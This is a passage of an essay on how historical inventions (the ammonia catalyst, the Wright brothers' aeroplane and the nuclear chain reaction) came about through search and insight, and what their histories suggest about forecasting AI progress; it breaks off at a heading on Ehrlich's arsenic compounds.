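The search for an ammonia catalyst had an unusually well-defined test. Chemists could calculate the most ammonia that any catalyst could give at a chosen temperature and pressure, so they knew that a poor result at 500 °C and 200 atmospheres came about because the catalyst was slow, not because the reaction was impossible. They could also rule out some conditions without an experiment, such as 500 °C and atmospheric pressure, where even a perfect catalyst would give only 0.13% ammonia.

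This does not quite prove that the search would succeed, because thermodynamics allows a chemist to calculate how much ammonia can exist, but not whether any substance will make it form quickly. Haber's demonstration with osmium proved that effective catalysts existed, so BASF, unlike the imaginary laboratory with 3,000 substances, was unsure only whether there was a cheap one. It therefore had much better grounds for continuing through a long run of failures.

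Theory gave almost no help in choosing the catalyst. Johnson concludes that chemists could find a suitable one only by making and testing each candidate. They did not understand how the iron catalyst worked until much later, and researchers were still working out the details when Stockholm University's *The Reaction Mechanism for Catalytic Ammonia Production Experimentally Determined* (2024) appeared.

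### How many catalysts they tried

Most accounts give the number 20,000, but not always for the same thing. Bosch used it for separate tests carried out "over the years", Johnson for materials and mixtures, and The Chemical Engineer's *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch* for the experiments Mittasch needed to perfect the catalyst. Another common count is about 2,500 substances in 6,500 tests by early 1912.

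These figures are compatible if 20,000 is the total number of tests. At 50 to 100 a week, 6,500 tests would take between 15 months and two and a half years, which fits a programme that began in 1909. Reaching 20,000 would take four to eight years, which could extend well into the First World War. Many tests must have repeated a material under different conditions, so Johnson's count of materials is probably too high.

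Most of the tests in the famous total came after the discovery and, as with Edison's bamboo, mainly served to improve something that already worked. Only 27 weeks passed between Haber's demonstration and the patent on mixed catalysts. At the full rate, BASF could have run at most 2,700 tests by then, and it probably ran far fewer because the standard test reactor dates from 1910.

The Swedish ore also made the search much smaller. With 80 elements to choose from, there are 82,160 possible groups of three, which would take about 21 years at 75 tests a week. If iron has to be one of the three, only 3,081 groups remain, and testing them takes about 41 weeks. (This ignores the proportions of the mixture, which multiply both numbers.)

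Chemists have been looking for a better catalyst ever since, with modest results. *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis*, which reports a study by the Fritz Haber Institute and the catalyst maker Clariant, describes the process as largely unchanged for over a century. Ruthenium catalysts, which came into commercial use in the 1990s, are more active but expensive. Some manufacturers now make the iron from the oxide wustite instead of magnetite. In *The Evolution of the Ammonia Synthesis Catalyst 'AmoMax®-CASALE'*, Clariant and its partner Casale present their wustite catalyst as a breakthrough after a century of small improvements. Topsoe (2025), another manufacturer, reports that wustite catalysts lost 30% of their activity in accelerated ageing tests, while magnetite catalysts lost only 10%. All three companies have products to sell, but they are arguing about which oxide to make the iron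 from. Iron's long use doesn't prove that it is the best possible catalyst, since any rival also has to compete with it on price.

### Whether more searching could have replaced the ideas

High pressure was the hardest idea to do without. Mittasch could have tested 20,000 materials at one atmosphere without finding a useful catalyst, and ammonia plants still run at high pressure. Le Chatelier had tried high pressure in 1901 and Nernst recommended it in 1907, so the idea was not very original, but there had been no reliable evidence that it was worth the danger and expense.

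The idea of using impure iron came from the search itself, after a sample gave a surprising result and the chemists asked why. They might have missed the Swedish ore, but they were already interested in additives and would probably have found a similar mixture soon.

Bosch's lined tube looks more like insight, because he thought of it after a systematic search of materials had failed. But he also mentions that his company later developed alloy steels that resisted hydrogen well enough to use, with patents from 1912 onwards. More searching could therefore have made this idea unnecessary too, though with some delay.

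### What could have been forecast in 1905, 1909 and 1911

In 1905 a well-informed chemist could have predicted that industry would soon fix nitrogen on a large scale, but would probably have expected it to use the electric arc. BASF's managing director attended a lecture on the Norwegian arc furnaces that November, and the next year the company agreed to develop arc plants in Norway. Haber's own measurements made ammonia synthesis look unpromising. A 20% chance of a commercial ammonia plant within ten years would have seemed a generous estimate, but BASF opened one in 1913.

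By July 1909 experts disagreed about whether the process could work in practice. According to the encyclopedia article *Haber, Fritz*, Nernst had given it up as technically impracticable, while BASF acquired the rights on Bosch's recommendation. The company could roughly plan the catalyst search because it knew how fast it could test, but it could not plan the reactor work because nobody yet knew what hot, compressed hydrogen would do to steel over several days. Synthetic indigo had taken BASF 17 years to develop, and at that pace the ammonia process would be ready in about 1926.

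By the spring of 1911 BASF had a cheap catalyst and a reactor that did not burst after 80 hours, and it withdrew from the arc process in Norway that year. An outsider who knew this could reasonably have expected a factory within two or three years, and the one at Oppau, near BASF's main works, started production in September 1913. Before then, the lined reactors, which BASF heated from outside, still buckled and exploded until the engineers learned to supply the heat from inside.

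## The aeroplane: control, wind-tunnel data and engine power

Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers in Dayton, Ohio, made the first controlled flights in a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903 at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. They had worked on the problem for a little over four years. Other inventors had been trying for a century, some with far more money. People who forecast AI disagree about what the aeroplane shows. Some credit the brothers' method, while others think engines had become light enough that somebody was bound to fly at about that time.

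### A century without progress

*The Invention of the Airplane* (Bradshaw and Lienert, 1991) lists the distances flown by 85 gliders and powered craft between 1809 and 1909. Of the 39 craft that people other than the Wrights tested up to 1906, only four went farther than 300 feet. The Wrights were flying 24 miles by 1905. Bradshaw returned to the data in 2005 and found that the distances flown by everyone else had trended slightly downwards up to the end of 1905.

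The exact slope of the trend lines in the 1991 study doesn't mean much, because they leave out craft that never got off the ground and because distance is a crude measure. A glider launched from a high hill, for example, has an advantage over a powered machine on flat ground. But these problems are far too small to explain the difference between 300 feet and 24 miles.

Bradshaw and Lienert found that most of the usual explanations for the Wright brothers' success applied to other inventors too. Many worked in teams, had little money or were good at building light, strong frames. Several also learned to glide before they thought about engines. The Wrights differed in wanting a craft that the pilot actively controlled, and in their method.

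### Twelve million aircraft

Most inventors built a complete glider or aeroplane and tested how far it flew in a field. Bradshaw and Lienert listed nine features that these inventors varied. They allowed 80 options for the number of wings, 20 for the wingspan, five each for the wing's curvature and its depth from front to back, four for its shape, and three each for four other features, such as the position of the tail. These options can be combined into 12,960,000 different designs.

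Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer who later became the Wrights' friend and adviser, tried to speed up this kind of search in 1896 by building a glider with six pairs of wings he could reposition. With all six pairs at the front, it was top-heavy. After many rearrangements, it flew 82 feet with five pairs in front and one behind, and 188 feet after he added an umbrella-like surface on top.

An inventor could measure how far a craft flew in a test but could not tell why it came down. If a glider landed after 80 feet, the cause might have been too little lift from the wings, too much drag from the frame, or a pilot's mistake in a gust of wind. Inventors therefore had little idea what to change, and often replaced a fairly good craft with one that could not fly at all. One common approach, which Bradshaw calls "more is better", was to add parts. The English inventor Phillips built a machine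 with nearly 200 narrow wings, unaware that the ones in front disturbed the air for the ones behind.

Suppose the features did not interact, and an inventor could measure the effect of each one separately. The inventor could hold eight features fixed, try every option for the ninth, keep the best and go on to the next. This would take 80 + 20 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 126 trials instead of 12,960,000. Simon's burglar saves trials in the same way when each dial of the safe clicks at its correct setting.

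The Wrights came close to this by *functional decomposition*, splitting an invention into parts with separate requirements and testing each part alone. The split dated from 1799, when the English engineer George Cayley realised that a bird's wing both lifts and propels, and that a machine could have fixed wings for lift and something else for propulsion. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to engineers in Chicago, Wilbur Wright (1901) divided the difficulties into making wings, generating and applying power, and balancing and steering. He thought others had more or less solved the first two.

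### A kite and two disappointing gliders

Wilbur became actively interested in flight in 1896, when the German engineer Otto Lilienthal died in a glider crash. Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides, steering by swinging his body. The brothers calculated that these glides added up to only about five hours in the air over five years. Wilbur compared this to learning to ride a bicycle in ten-second lessons and then setting off through a crowded street.

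Many of the Wrights' rivals wanted an aircraft that would right itself, but the Wrights knew from bicycles that a rider can manage an unstable machine by correcting it quickly. To keep the wings level, they decided to twist them so that one end met the air at a steeper angle than the other and produced more lift. They tested this "wing-warping" in 1899 on a biplane kite with a five-foot span, and it worked. The test was cheap, put nobody at risk and concerned only one part of the problem of flight.

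The Wright brothers built their first full-size glider in 1900. According to Lilienthal's published tables, it should have carried a man in a 21-mile-an-hour wind with the wings tilted up by 3°. In a 25-mile-an-hour wind it needed nearly 20°, and the brothers got about two minutes of practice instead of the hours they had hoped for. Wilbur listed three possible causes: the wings were too flat, the cloth leaked air, or the tables were wrong. The brothers gave the 1901 glider the curvature Lilienthal had used and almost twice the wing area. According to NASA, it produced only a third of the predicted lift.

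One of its glides covered 389 feet, which was very good for the time. But the Wrights had calculated how much the glider should lift, so they knew something was wrong. An inventor who judged a craft by distance might have been pleased and built a slightly larger one.

### The wind tunnel

Engineers calculated the lift of a wing with this formula:

lift = *k* × *V*² × *A* × *C*

Here *V* is the speed of the air in miles an hour, *A* is the area of the wing in square feet, and *C* is a number from Lilienthal's tables that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The term *k* is Smeaton's coefficient, which gives the pressure of moving air on a flat surface. It dated from eighteenth-century work on windmills, and the accepted value was 0.005.

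The brothers concluded from their measurements at Kitty Hawk that *k* was closer to 0.0033, which reduces the predicted lift by about a third. But the glider had produced only a third of the lift originally predicted, so even the corrected prediction was about twice the actual lift, and there had to be another error.

Back in Dayton, the Wright brothers mounted a small curved wing and a flat plate on a horizontal bicycle wheel, fixed the wheel to the front of a bicycle and rode through the streets. If the tables were right, the forces on the two surfaces would balance and the wheel would stay still, but it turned. The result was too rough to use, so they built a wind tunnel. The National Park Service's *Wind Tunnel Tests, 1901* describes a wooden box six feet long and 16 inches square, with a fan that blew air through it at about 25 miles an hour. It held two balances the brothers had designed,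 one for measuring lift and one for drag.

The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* explains that the wind-tunnel tests showed Lilienthal's tables were mostly correct, but that the Wright brothers had applied them to wings of different proportions. Their 1901 wings were 22 feet wide and 7 feet deep. The tests showed that long, narrow wings worked better and that the highest point of the wing's curve should be near the front edge.

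NASA's *Wright Wind Tunnel Models* lists the small steel wings for which data survive. Twelve of them cover every combination of two types of curve, two proportions (square, and six times as wide as deep) and three degrees of curvature, so the brothers did not have to assume that these features acted independently. They had narrowed the search by dividing the aircraft into parts, and then searched part of the remaining space exhaustively. They based the wing of their 1902 glider on the average performance of three models and never tested its exact shape in the tunnel. This suggests that they had learned how lift varied with shape and were not just choosing the best model they had tested.

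### Putting the parts together

The 1902 glider had enough lift, but its controls did not always work as intended. Twisting a wing to give it more lift also gave it more drag, so that wing slowed down and the glider could turn the wrong way. The Wright brothers had first met this problem in 1901. It had not shown up with their kite because the strings held the kite in place. They first added a fixed tail. After Orville spent a sleepless night thinking about the problem, they replaced the tail with a movable rudder and connected it to the wing-warping wires.

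Bradshaw and Lienert seem too generous in saying that the Wrights had largely solved the control problem by 1899. Functional decomposition is good at finding faults within a part, but a fault in how the parts affect each other may appear only when the whole machine flies. The method still helped, because by 1902 the brothers trusted their lift figures and had far fewer possible causes of a fault to consider.

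The Wright brothers found no usable theory for designing a propeller, so they treated a blade as a wing that travels in a spiral, with its lift pushing the aircraft forwards. This let them use their data on wings, and they went back to the wind tunnel to test blade shapes. They could then calculate how much engine power they needed, and they built their own engine when they could not buy a suitable one.

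### Whether engines decided the date

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues that engine power affected the date of the aeroplane's invention more than control or wind-tunnel data did. He plots the power-to-weight ratio of engines over time and finds that powered flight arrived at about the point where they matched the flight muscles of birds. He says he guessed this result before collecting any data, though he already knew when the aeroplane had arrived. On his account, insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade. He is mainly interested in whether computing power might play the same part in AI.

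Kokotajlo acknowledges weaknesses in his data. His assistant could not find the power or weight of many early engines. For most steam engines he had only the weight of the whole locomotive, and he guessed that the engine made up about half of it. The line for birds comes from a single species. He calls the case weak evidence and would like to see a study of other inventions with a counterpart in nature.

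Figures from the period support him on engine weight. Introducing Wilbur's 1901 lecture, Chanute recalled that the lightest steam engine 15 years earlier had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, and said that gas engines now weighed between 12½ and 15. At 60 pounds per horsepower, the Wrights' engine of about 12 horsepower would have weighed about 720 pounds, nearly as much as their whole aeroplane with its pilot. They therefore could not have flown this machine in 1886, even with perfect wings and controls.

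But a light engine was not enough for two other well-funded projects to succeed. Hiram Maxim, who had made his fortune from the machine gun, spent £20,000 on a steam-powered aircraft with a wingspan of over 100 feet. He tested it in 1894 on a track with guard rails to hold it down. It rose about two feet and broke a rail, and he shut it down. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, launched a piloted machine from a houseboat on the Potomac in October and December 1903, and both times it fell into the river. His last attempt came nine days before the Wrights flew, according to American Heritage.

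| Machine | Approximate weight, ready to fly | Approximate engine power | Weight per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim, 1894 | 8,000 lb | 360 hp | 22 lb |
| Langley, 1903 | 750 lb | 52 hp | 14 lb |
| Wright, 1903 | 750 lb | 12 hp | 62 lb |

The Wrights succeeded with by far the weakest engine for the weight it had to carry. Wilbur thought Maxim's machine failed because nobody could balance or steer it. Langley's machine is less clear evidence about control, because it went into the water before steering mattered much, and its frame was weak.

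None of this refutes Kokotajlo's actual claim, which is about the decade. Testing it would require knowing when someone else would have flown if the Wrights had not. Bradshaw and Lienert point out that details of the Wright craft became widely available with the 1906 patent and several other inventors had matched the Wrights by 1909. Since these rivals caught up within three years, after a century of almost no progress, they had probably lacked knowledge. But by then French inventors also had a very light new engine, the Antoinette, so it is hard to separate the effect of the knowledge from that of the engine.

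Copying was also harder than this suggests. The French engineer Robert Esnault-Pelterie built what he considered a perfect copy of a Wright glider, and its failure persuaded many Europeans that the brothers were bluffing. According to The Henry Ford's *The Wrights*, the brothers' secrecy kept copycats away until Wilbur flew in public in France in 1908.

In a letter of 1 January 1908, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur repeated his prediction that his rivals would need at least five years to find an independent solution. He noted that two years had passed since French inventors had promised to surpass him in three months. Twelve days later, Henri Farman flew a circle of more than a kilometre in France. Wilbur could have defended his prediction, because Farman's machine was not fully independent of the Wrights' published work and had no proper means of keeping its wings level. He was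 also trying to sell aeroplanes and had reason to exaggerate his lead. Even so, five years from his letter is January 1913, less than ten years after his own first flight.

Kokotajlo is therefore probably right that powered flight would have come within a decade or so of 1903 without the Wrights. But his theory does not explain why gliders improved so little. A glider needs no engine, and Cayley had the basic idea of fixed wings in 1799, yet nobody built one with full control until 1902. (Heavy engines may have mattered indirectly, since Chanute says they had put most engineers off the whole subject.)

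### The space and the test

Inventors had known the parts of an aeroplane since Cayley, and most options for each part were ordinary shapes that anyone could make from wood, cloth and wire. But inventors lacked a good way to test these options. Until 1901 they judged a craft mainly by how far it flew, which depended on every part, as well as the weather and the pilot. The wind tunnel measured the lift and drag of a wing on its own.

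The Wrights also knew what each part had to achieve, so they knew when to stop. In Bradshaw's example, the wings of a 45-kilo glider carrying an 80-kilo pilot must lift 125 kilos. Once the brothers had a wing that could lift the required weight, they did not need to find the best possible one. An existing formula also let them predict the lift of a full-size wing from a model a few inches long.

### How many wings they tried

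Accounts of how many wing shapes the Wright brothers tested in their wind tunnel range from about 30 to more than 200, mostly because they count different stages. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says the brothers tried some 200 shapes in October and early November 1901, mainly to get the tunnel working properly, and then used 38 models in the formal tests. NASA counts between one and two hundred models in the early stage and about 30 in the later one. The National Park Service's figure of more than 200 seems to cover both stages. Bradshaw and Lienert mention 50 designs in three weeks. Their figure may include pairs of wings tested together as biplanes, since the brothers gave some of these pairs separate numbers and the numbers run up to 51.

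Both the smaller space and the faster test were necessary, as shown by a rough calculation comparing the historical rate of 85 craft in a century with the tunnel's 50 models in three weeks.

| | Whole craft, 85 in 100 years | Tunnel models, 50 in three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination (12,960,000) | 15 million years | 15,000 years |
| One feature at a time (126) | 150 years | 8 weeks |

(A wind tunnel of this kind could not really test all nine features, and inventors did not need to try every design, because many different ones can fly.)

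### Whether more searching could have replaced the ideas

The psychologist Johnson-Laird argues in *Flying bicycles* (2005) that the Wright brothers' thinking lay outside the psychological theories of the time and the computer programs based on them. He emphasises that they used a mental model of one system, such as the wing, to work out a theory of another, such as the propeller. They were also good at finding counterexamples to arguments.

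Bradshaw would call analogy another way of generating candidates, and he cites inventors who copied songbirds, bats and beetles. But these inventors copied the animals' appearance, and their machines were mostly bad. The Wrights saw that a propeller blade and a wing do the same thing to the air. This analogy gave them a theory and data as well as a shape to try, and a list of possible blade shapes would not have included the analogy. Still, the brothers could have tested a few hundred blades without any theory, and would quite likely have found a usable one after some months.

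There is a stronger case that control was a real insight. Rivals who wanted an aircraft that balanced itself had no reason to look for a way to twist the wings, and Chanute did not fully appreciate active control even after watching the Wrights use it. More test flights might eventually have changed their minds, but each flight was expensive and could kill the pilot, as one killed Lilienthal.

Kokotajlo suggests that stronger engines could have made many of these ideas unnecessary. He says that with engines a hundred times more powerful for their weight, people could have flown very simple, inefficient craft, such as one with rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity would not keep it stable. More power would probably have made a working design easier to find, but the pilot of this craft would still have needed a way to control it.

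### What a contemporary could have forecast

As the Wright brothers left Kitty Hawk in August 1901, 28 months before their first powered flight, Wilbur predicted that people would fly one day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. *Not within a Thousand Years*, a page about that season's experiments, quotes this version from Wilbur's own later account and takes its title from Orville's recollection of the same remark. According to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, Wilbur recalled in 1908 that he had said 50 years.

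Wilbur knew as much about the problem as anyone alive, and he had just spent weeks with the best evidence available. He was discouraged because two gliders had failed for reasons he didn't understand. The main errors were an old coefficient and a table applied to the wrong shape of wing, and he could not know that a few months of measurement would correct both. His mood changed quickly, and in his lecture that September he told the engineers that the age of flying machines would arrive once people had solved balance and steering.

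In October 1903, just after Langley's first crash and ten weeks before the Wrights flew, the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take between one and ten million years. The writer was presumably joking, but inventors working at their usual rate would have needed about that long if only one of Bradshaw and Lienert's 12,960,000 designs had worked.

Someone who followed engines instead of aircraft could have made a better forecast. By Chanute's figures, engine weight per horsepower had fallen to about a quarter of its earlier value in 15 years, so an observer in 1901 had good reason to expect that power would soon stop being the obstacle. They would still have had to guess how long it would take to solve the problem of control, and the repeated failures gave little reason for optimism.

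The brothers were far less uncertain after the 1902 glider. They had measured lift, drag and the thrust of their propellers, and practised with the controls. Bradshaw reports that they wrote the press release announcing their success before leaving Dayton for Kitty Hawk in 1903, and their father issued it when their telegram arrived. They needed almost two more years to build a practical aeroplane. American Heritage describes how, by October 1905, they could bank, turn, fly figures of eight and stay up for half an hour.

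## The nuclear chain reaction: an idea that waited for the right element

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron (an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei) splits a nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split other nuclei. Nuclear power stations and atomic bombs depend on this process. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew of a nucleus that would split in this way. A team led by the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi built the first reactor to sustain one, in Chicago in December 1942.

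Writers who argue that nobody can foresee an insight cite this case more often than any other, mainly because a great physicist dismissed atomic power shortly before Szilard had his idea.

### Rutherford's arithmetic

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that hopes of getting power from splitting atoms were "moonshine". Reports of his words differ. In *Marsh of Science* (1933), a short cable in the Evening Star, a New Zealand newspaper, he dismisses such hopes outright. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version in which he was speaking only of what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

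Rutherford had good reasons for saying this. The year before, two physicists at his Cambridge laboratory had fired accelerated protons at lithium and split its nuclei. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), but only about one proton in 100 million caused a split. If each proton carried 1 MeV, the experimenters put in nearly six million times as much energy as they got out. Rutherford was right about this method, and nobody has made useful power with it since.

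### Two neutrons for one

Szilard had fled Berlin for London that spring. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) describes reading about the speech in the newspapers and thinking it over as he walked through the city. As he crossed the road at a traffic light, it occurred to him that a large enough mass of an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction.

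This avoided Rutherford's difficulty. A nucleus repels protons because both have a positive charge, but it does not repel neutrons, which James Chadwick had identified only in 1932. The reaction would also produce its own neutrons, so nobody would have to spend energy on firing each one.

Let *k* be the average number of neutrons from each split that go on to split another nucleus. One split then leads to *k*ⁿ splits at the *n*th step.

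| *k* | Splits at the 80th step |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 |
| 2 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

In a chain reaction, *k* is the average number of new splits that each split causes. With *k* = 2, a chain that starts with one nucleus has split about 2.4 × 10²⁴ nuclei after 80 doublings, which is nearly a kilogram of uranium. With *k* = 1.1, the chain reaches the same total but needs several hundred more steps. With *k* = 0.9, each starting split leads to only about ten in all before the reaction dies out. Some neutrons always escape through the surface or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split, so *k* is lower than the number of neutrons each split releases. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, which is why Szilard specified a large mass.

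The computer scientist Stuart Russell retells the story in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI under human control. He says the problem of releasing nuclear energy went from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours. Russell thinks general AI also needs new ideas, and concludes that nobody can predict when it will arrive and that betting against human ingenuity would be rash.

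The 24-hour figure is doubtful. Atomic Archive quotes another recollection in which Szilard dated the idea to October 1933. Badash and his co-authors report that Szilard took Rutherford a different scheme, a chain of protons and helium nuclei, and later said he had been thrown out of Rutherford's office. They suggest that this rebuff may have turned his attention to neutrons, in which case the idea took longer than a day. The claim that the problem was "essentially solved" is a bigger exaggeration, because Szilard knew of no element that would work.

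### Ninety-two elements and £2,000

Szilard's first candidate was beryllium. According to the published figures, its nucleus weighed more than the two helium nuclei and one neutron it could break into, so breaking up should have released energy. He thought a neutron might trigger this. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. In *Biographical Data and List of Publications of Leo Szilard*, Szilard says that measurements he made with six colleagues helped lead the physicist Hans Bethe to correct the figure. The Wright brothers had similarly lost time to an old coefficient.

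Szilard then decided to test all 92 elements. He expected the work to be boring, so he planned to hire somebody to do it. He needed about £2,000, but other physicists showed no enthusiasm, and one told him he might get the money in Russia but never in England. The chemist Chaim Weizmann understood the idea and tried to raise the money, but failed.

In the spring of 1934, Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction. He later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret because he feared that someone could use it to make a bomb. In an early version of the application, he named uranium and thorium as examples of elements heavy enough to release energy by breaking up. He cited their ordinary radioactivity, in which a nucleus throws off a small piece, as the sign that they were unstable, and did not predict that they would split in two.

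His last candidate was indium. It has only two natural isotopes (forms of an element with different masses), but it showed three kinds of radioactivity after neutrons struck it, and he wondered whether the neutrons were splitting it. In 1938 he found that one of the three came instead from an ordinary indium nucleus with extra energy. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent.

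### How Fermi's group misread uranium

Fermi's group in Rome had begun its own systematic search in 1934, bombarding one element after another with neutrons to make new radioactive substances. When they bombarded uranium, the heaviest element known, they found several substances that emitted electrons. A nucleus that emits an electron gains one unit of positive charge and moves up one place in the periodic table. Uranium is element 92, so the group seemed to have made element 93 and perhaps heavier ones.

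This was a reasonable inference, because neutrons had never done more than chip a small piece off a nucleus or stick to it. Fermi thought it too early to claim new elements, though the Italian press claimed them anyway.

That same year, the German chemist Ida Noddack objected that the group had compared its products only with elements fairly close to uranium. She suggested that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces, which would be isotopes of much lighter elements. She did not support the idea with an experiment or calculation, and physicists ignored her.

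Chemists in Berlin and Paris spent the next few years trying to identify what uranium produced. By 1938 they had studied as many as 16 sources of radioactivity and attributed 10 of them to elements heavier than uranium. Fermi received the Nobel Prize that December, partly for this work.

The same month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were trying to isolate what they thought was radium. The usual method was to add barium, which behaves like radium and carries it out of solution, and then to separate the two. This time the radioactivity stayed with the barium. Hahn had more than thirty years' experience of such separations, and he and Strassmann concluded that the radioactive substance was barium, which has little more than half the mass of uranium. But they wrote that this went "against all previous experience in nuclear physics" and might be a false result.

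Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped from Germany to Sweden. She and her nephew, Otto Frisch, worked out an explanation over Christmas by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid. An incoming neutron can stretch the drop until the positive charges at its two ends push each other apart and it breaks in the middle. They calculated that the pieces would fly apart with about 200 MeV of energy, and that the mass lost in the split would supply it. Frisch called the process fission.

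On 13 January 1939 Otto Frisch detected the fission fragments electrically. By the end of the month, laboratories in New York, Washington and Baltimore had detected them too. At Berkeley the physicist Robert Oppenheimer at first thought he had proved that fission was impossible, but a few hours later he saw the signals on a colleague's oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about bombs.

### From fission to a reactor

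Physicists still had to find out whether fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor, rented a gram of radium and put it in a block of beryllium, which gave him a source of slow neutrons. Any fast neutrons that uranium gave off when exposed to this source had to come from fission. At Columbia University on 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected fast neutrons within an afternoon. Fermi's group and a team in Paris found them independently. Badash and his co-authors report that early counts gave an average of 2 or 3.5 neutrons per fission, and that the correct value is about 2.5.

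Each fission releases well over one neutron on average, but most of natural uranium is an isotope that absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Slow neutrons are much better at splitting the rare isotope, uranium-235, so the designers needed a material that would slow neutrons down without absorbing too many. Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tried water in the spring of 1939. At first they thought it would work, but the physicist George Placzek showed that it would not. In July, Szilard calculated that graphite was more promising.

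Fermi's team then built dozens of experimental piles of graphite and uranium, getting purer materials as they went. On 2 December 1942, one sustained a chain reaction. This stage looked more like BASF's work on ammonia, because the team had a known goal and could measure how close each attempt came.

### The space and the test

The candidates were the elements of the periodic table, a short and public list, but testing them was difficult. Szilard wanted to know whether an element gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, which would have been a good test even for someone who did not know why it did so. Fermi's group looked at the radioactivity left afterwards. From this they could tell that neutrons had changed uranium, but they had to work out what it had changed into, and they considered only elements near it in the table.

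### How many elements they tried

By Fermi's later count, his group bombarded 63 elements, and 37 became clearly radioactive. The search was fast and thorough, and it included the right element within months. Szilard examined only beryllium and indium closely, and both were wrong.

These totals are therefore weak evidence of who came closer. Fermi's group produced fission in 1934 without recognising it, while Szilard, who would have known what to do with it, did not look at uranium.

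### Whether more searching could have replaced the ideas

More of Fermi's kind of search would probably not have helped. Physicists and chemists worked on uranium for over four years after his first experiments, and they assigned most of the new substances they found to elements beyond uranium, which seemed to confirm the mistake. They lacked the concept of a nucleus splitting in two. Even when the Rome group later looked for particles flying out of uranium, it missed the fragments, because the aluminium foil it used to block the sample's natural radiation also stopped them.

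However, Szilard could well have found the right element by searching, without knowing about fission. In 1939 the neutron test took an afternoon once he had the equipment. At one element a day, testing all 92 would have taken about three months. He had helped to discover the method behind the neutron source in the summer of 1934, using a London hospital's radium, so he might have found by about 1935 that uranium worked. This estimate is rough because Zinn's detector was already built when Szilard arrived at Columbia, and building a suitable one earlier could have taken many months.

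It is harder to see how a search could have replaced the idea of the chain reaction, because without that idea nobody had much reason to count neutrons. But more people had the idea than the traffic-light story suggests. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau said in 1934 that a reaction started by neutrons would solve the problem if it released more neutrons. John Dunning, who confirmed fission at Columbia, wrote in his notebook in January 1939 that he had been considering such a reaction since 1932–35.

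### What a contemporary could have forecast

Badash and his co-authors collected many of the forecasts that scientists made before and after they recognised fission in January 1939.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane | People will use atomic energy, but only after travelling to the moon |
| December 1934 | Albert Einstein | Efforts to release the energy are fruitless (newspaper headline) |
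| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie | Researchers will learn to produce explosive chain reactions |
| January 1936 | Niels Bohr | The goal looks more remote as knowledge advances |
| *January 1939* | | *Physicists recognise fission* |
| February 1939 | Enrico Fermi | 10% chance of a chain reaction |
| April 1939 | Niels Bohr | A bomb would take the entire efforts of a country |
| Spring 1939 | G. P. Thomson | Even odds of a power source, much lower odds of a bomb |
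| September 1939 | Henry Tizard | Nobody can make a bomb |
| Spring 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls | A few kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb |

Before 1939 the forecasts ranged from near certainty to near impossibility, and they did not become more hopeful as the discovery approached. Einstein compared the task to shooting birds in the dark where there are few birds, which was a fair description of firing protons at nuclei. Rutherford was more open than his famous remark suggests. In January 1936 he said that slow neutrons offered new possibilities if someone could find a cheap way to produce them in quantity. A chain reaction does exactly that, but he could not say when or whether anyone would find one. (The philosopher Karl Popper later argued that nobody can predict a new idea in detail without already having it.)

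The later forecasts still differed, but on questions that physicists could answer by measurement or calculation. Bohr thought it absurd to expect anyone to separate enough uranium-235. He was roughly right about how much effort it would take, but the wartime American bomb project made that effort.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017), who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that even leading experts often think a technology is decades away shortly before it arrives. For example, he says that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before Fermi oversaw one. He adds that Fermi later put nuclear power fifty years off, but admits he has lost the source. He thinks that when experts cannot see how to do something, it feels much the same to them whether it is fifty years away or two.

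The 90% figure inverts the 10% in Szilard's account. Szilard recalled, some twenty years later, that Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at 10%. But Fermi was also setting up an experiment to find out, and within weeks he had seen the neutrons himself, so the episode is weak evidence of expert blindness. Szilard's letter to the Admiralty is much better evidence for Yudkowsky's point. In it, Szilard, who had believed in the chain reaction longer than almost anyone, gave up on it within days of Hahn and Strassmann's discovery.

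A more general objection is that people remember the moonshine speech because Rutherford was proved wrong so soon, and one case chosen for being striking cannot show how often this happens. Nuclear fusion went the other way. In 1922 the Cambridge physicist Francis Aston calculated that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back. Physicists have understood the principle ever since, but engineers are still trying to build a power station that uses it.

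## New medicines: mass screening against design from known biology

Drug companies have two main ways of finding a new medicine. They can test many compounds on diseased cells or animals to see which help, or they can pick a molecule in the body that seems to cause the disease and look for a compound that acts on it. The industry has used both for decades and keeps good records of the drugs that reach patients, so researchers can compare the results.

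### Ehrlich's arsenic compounds

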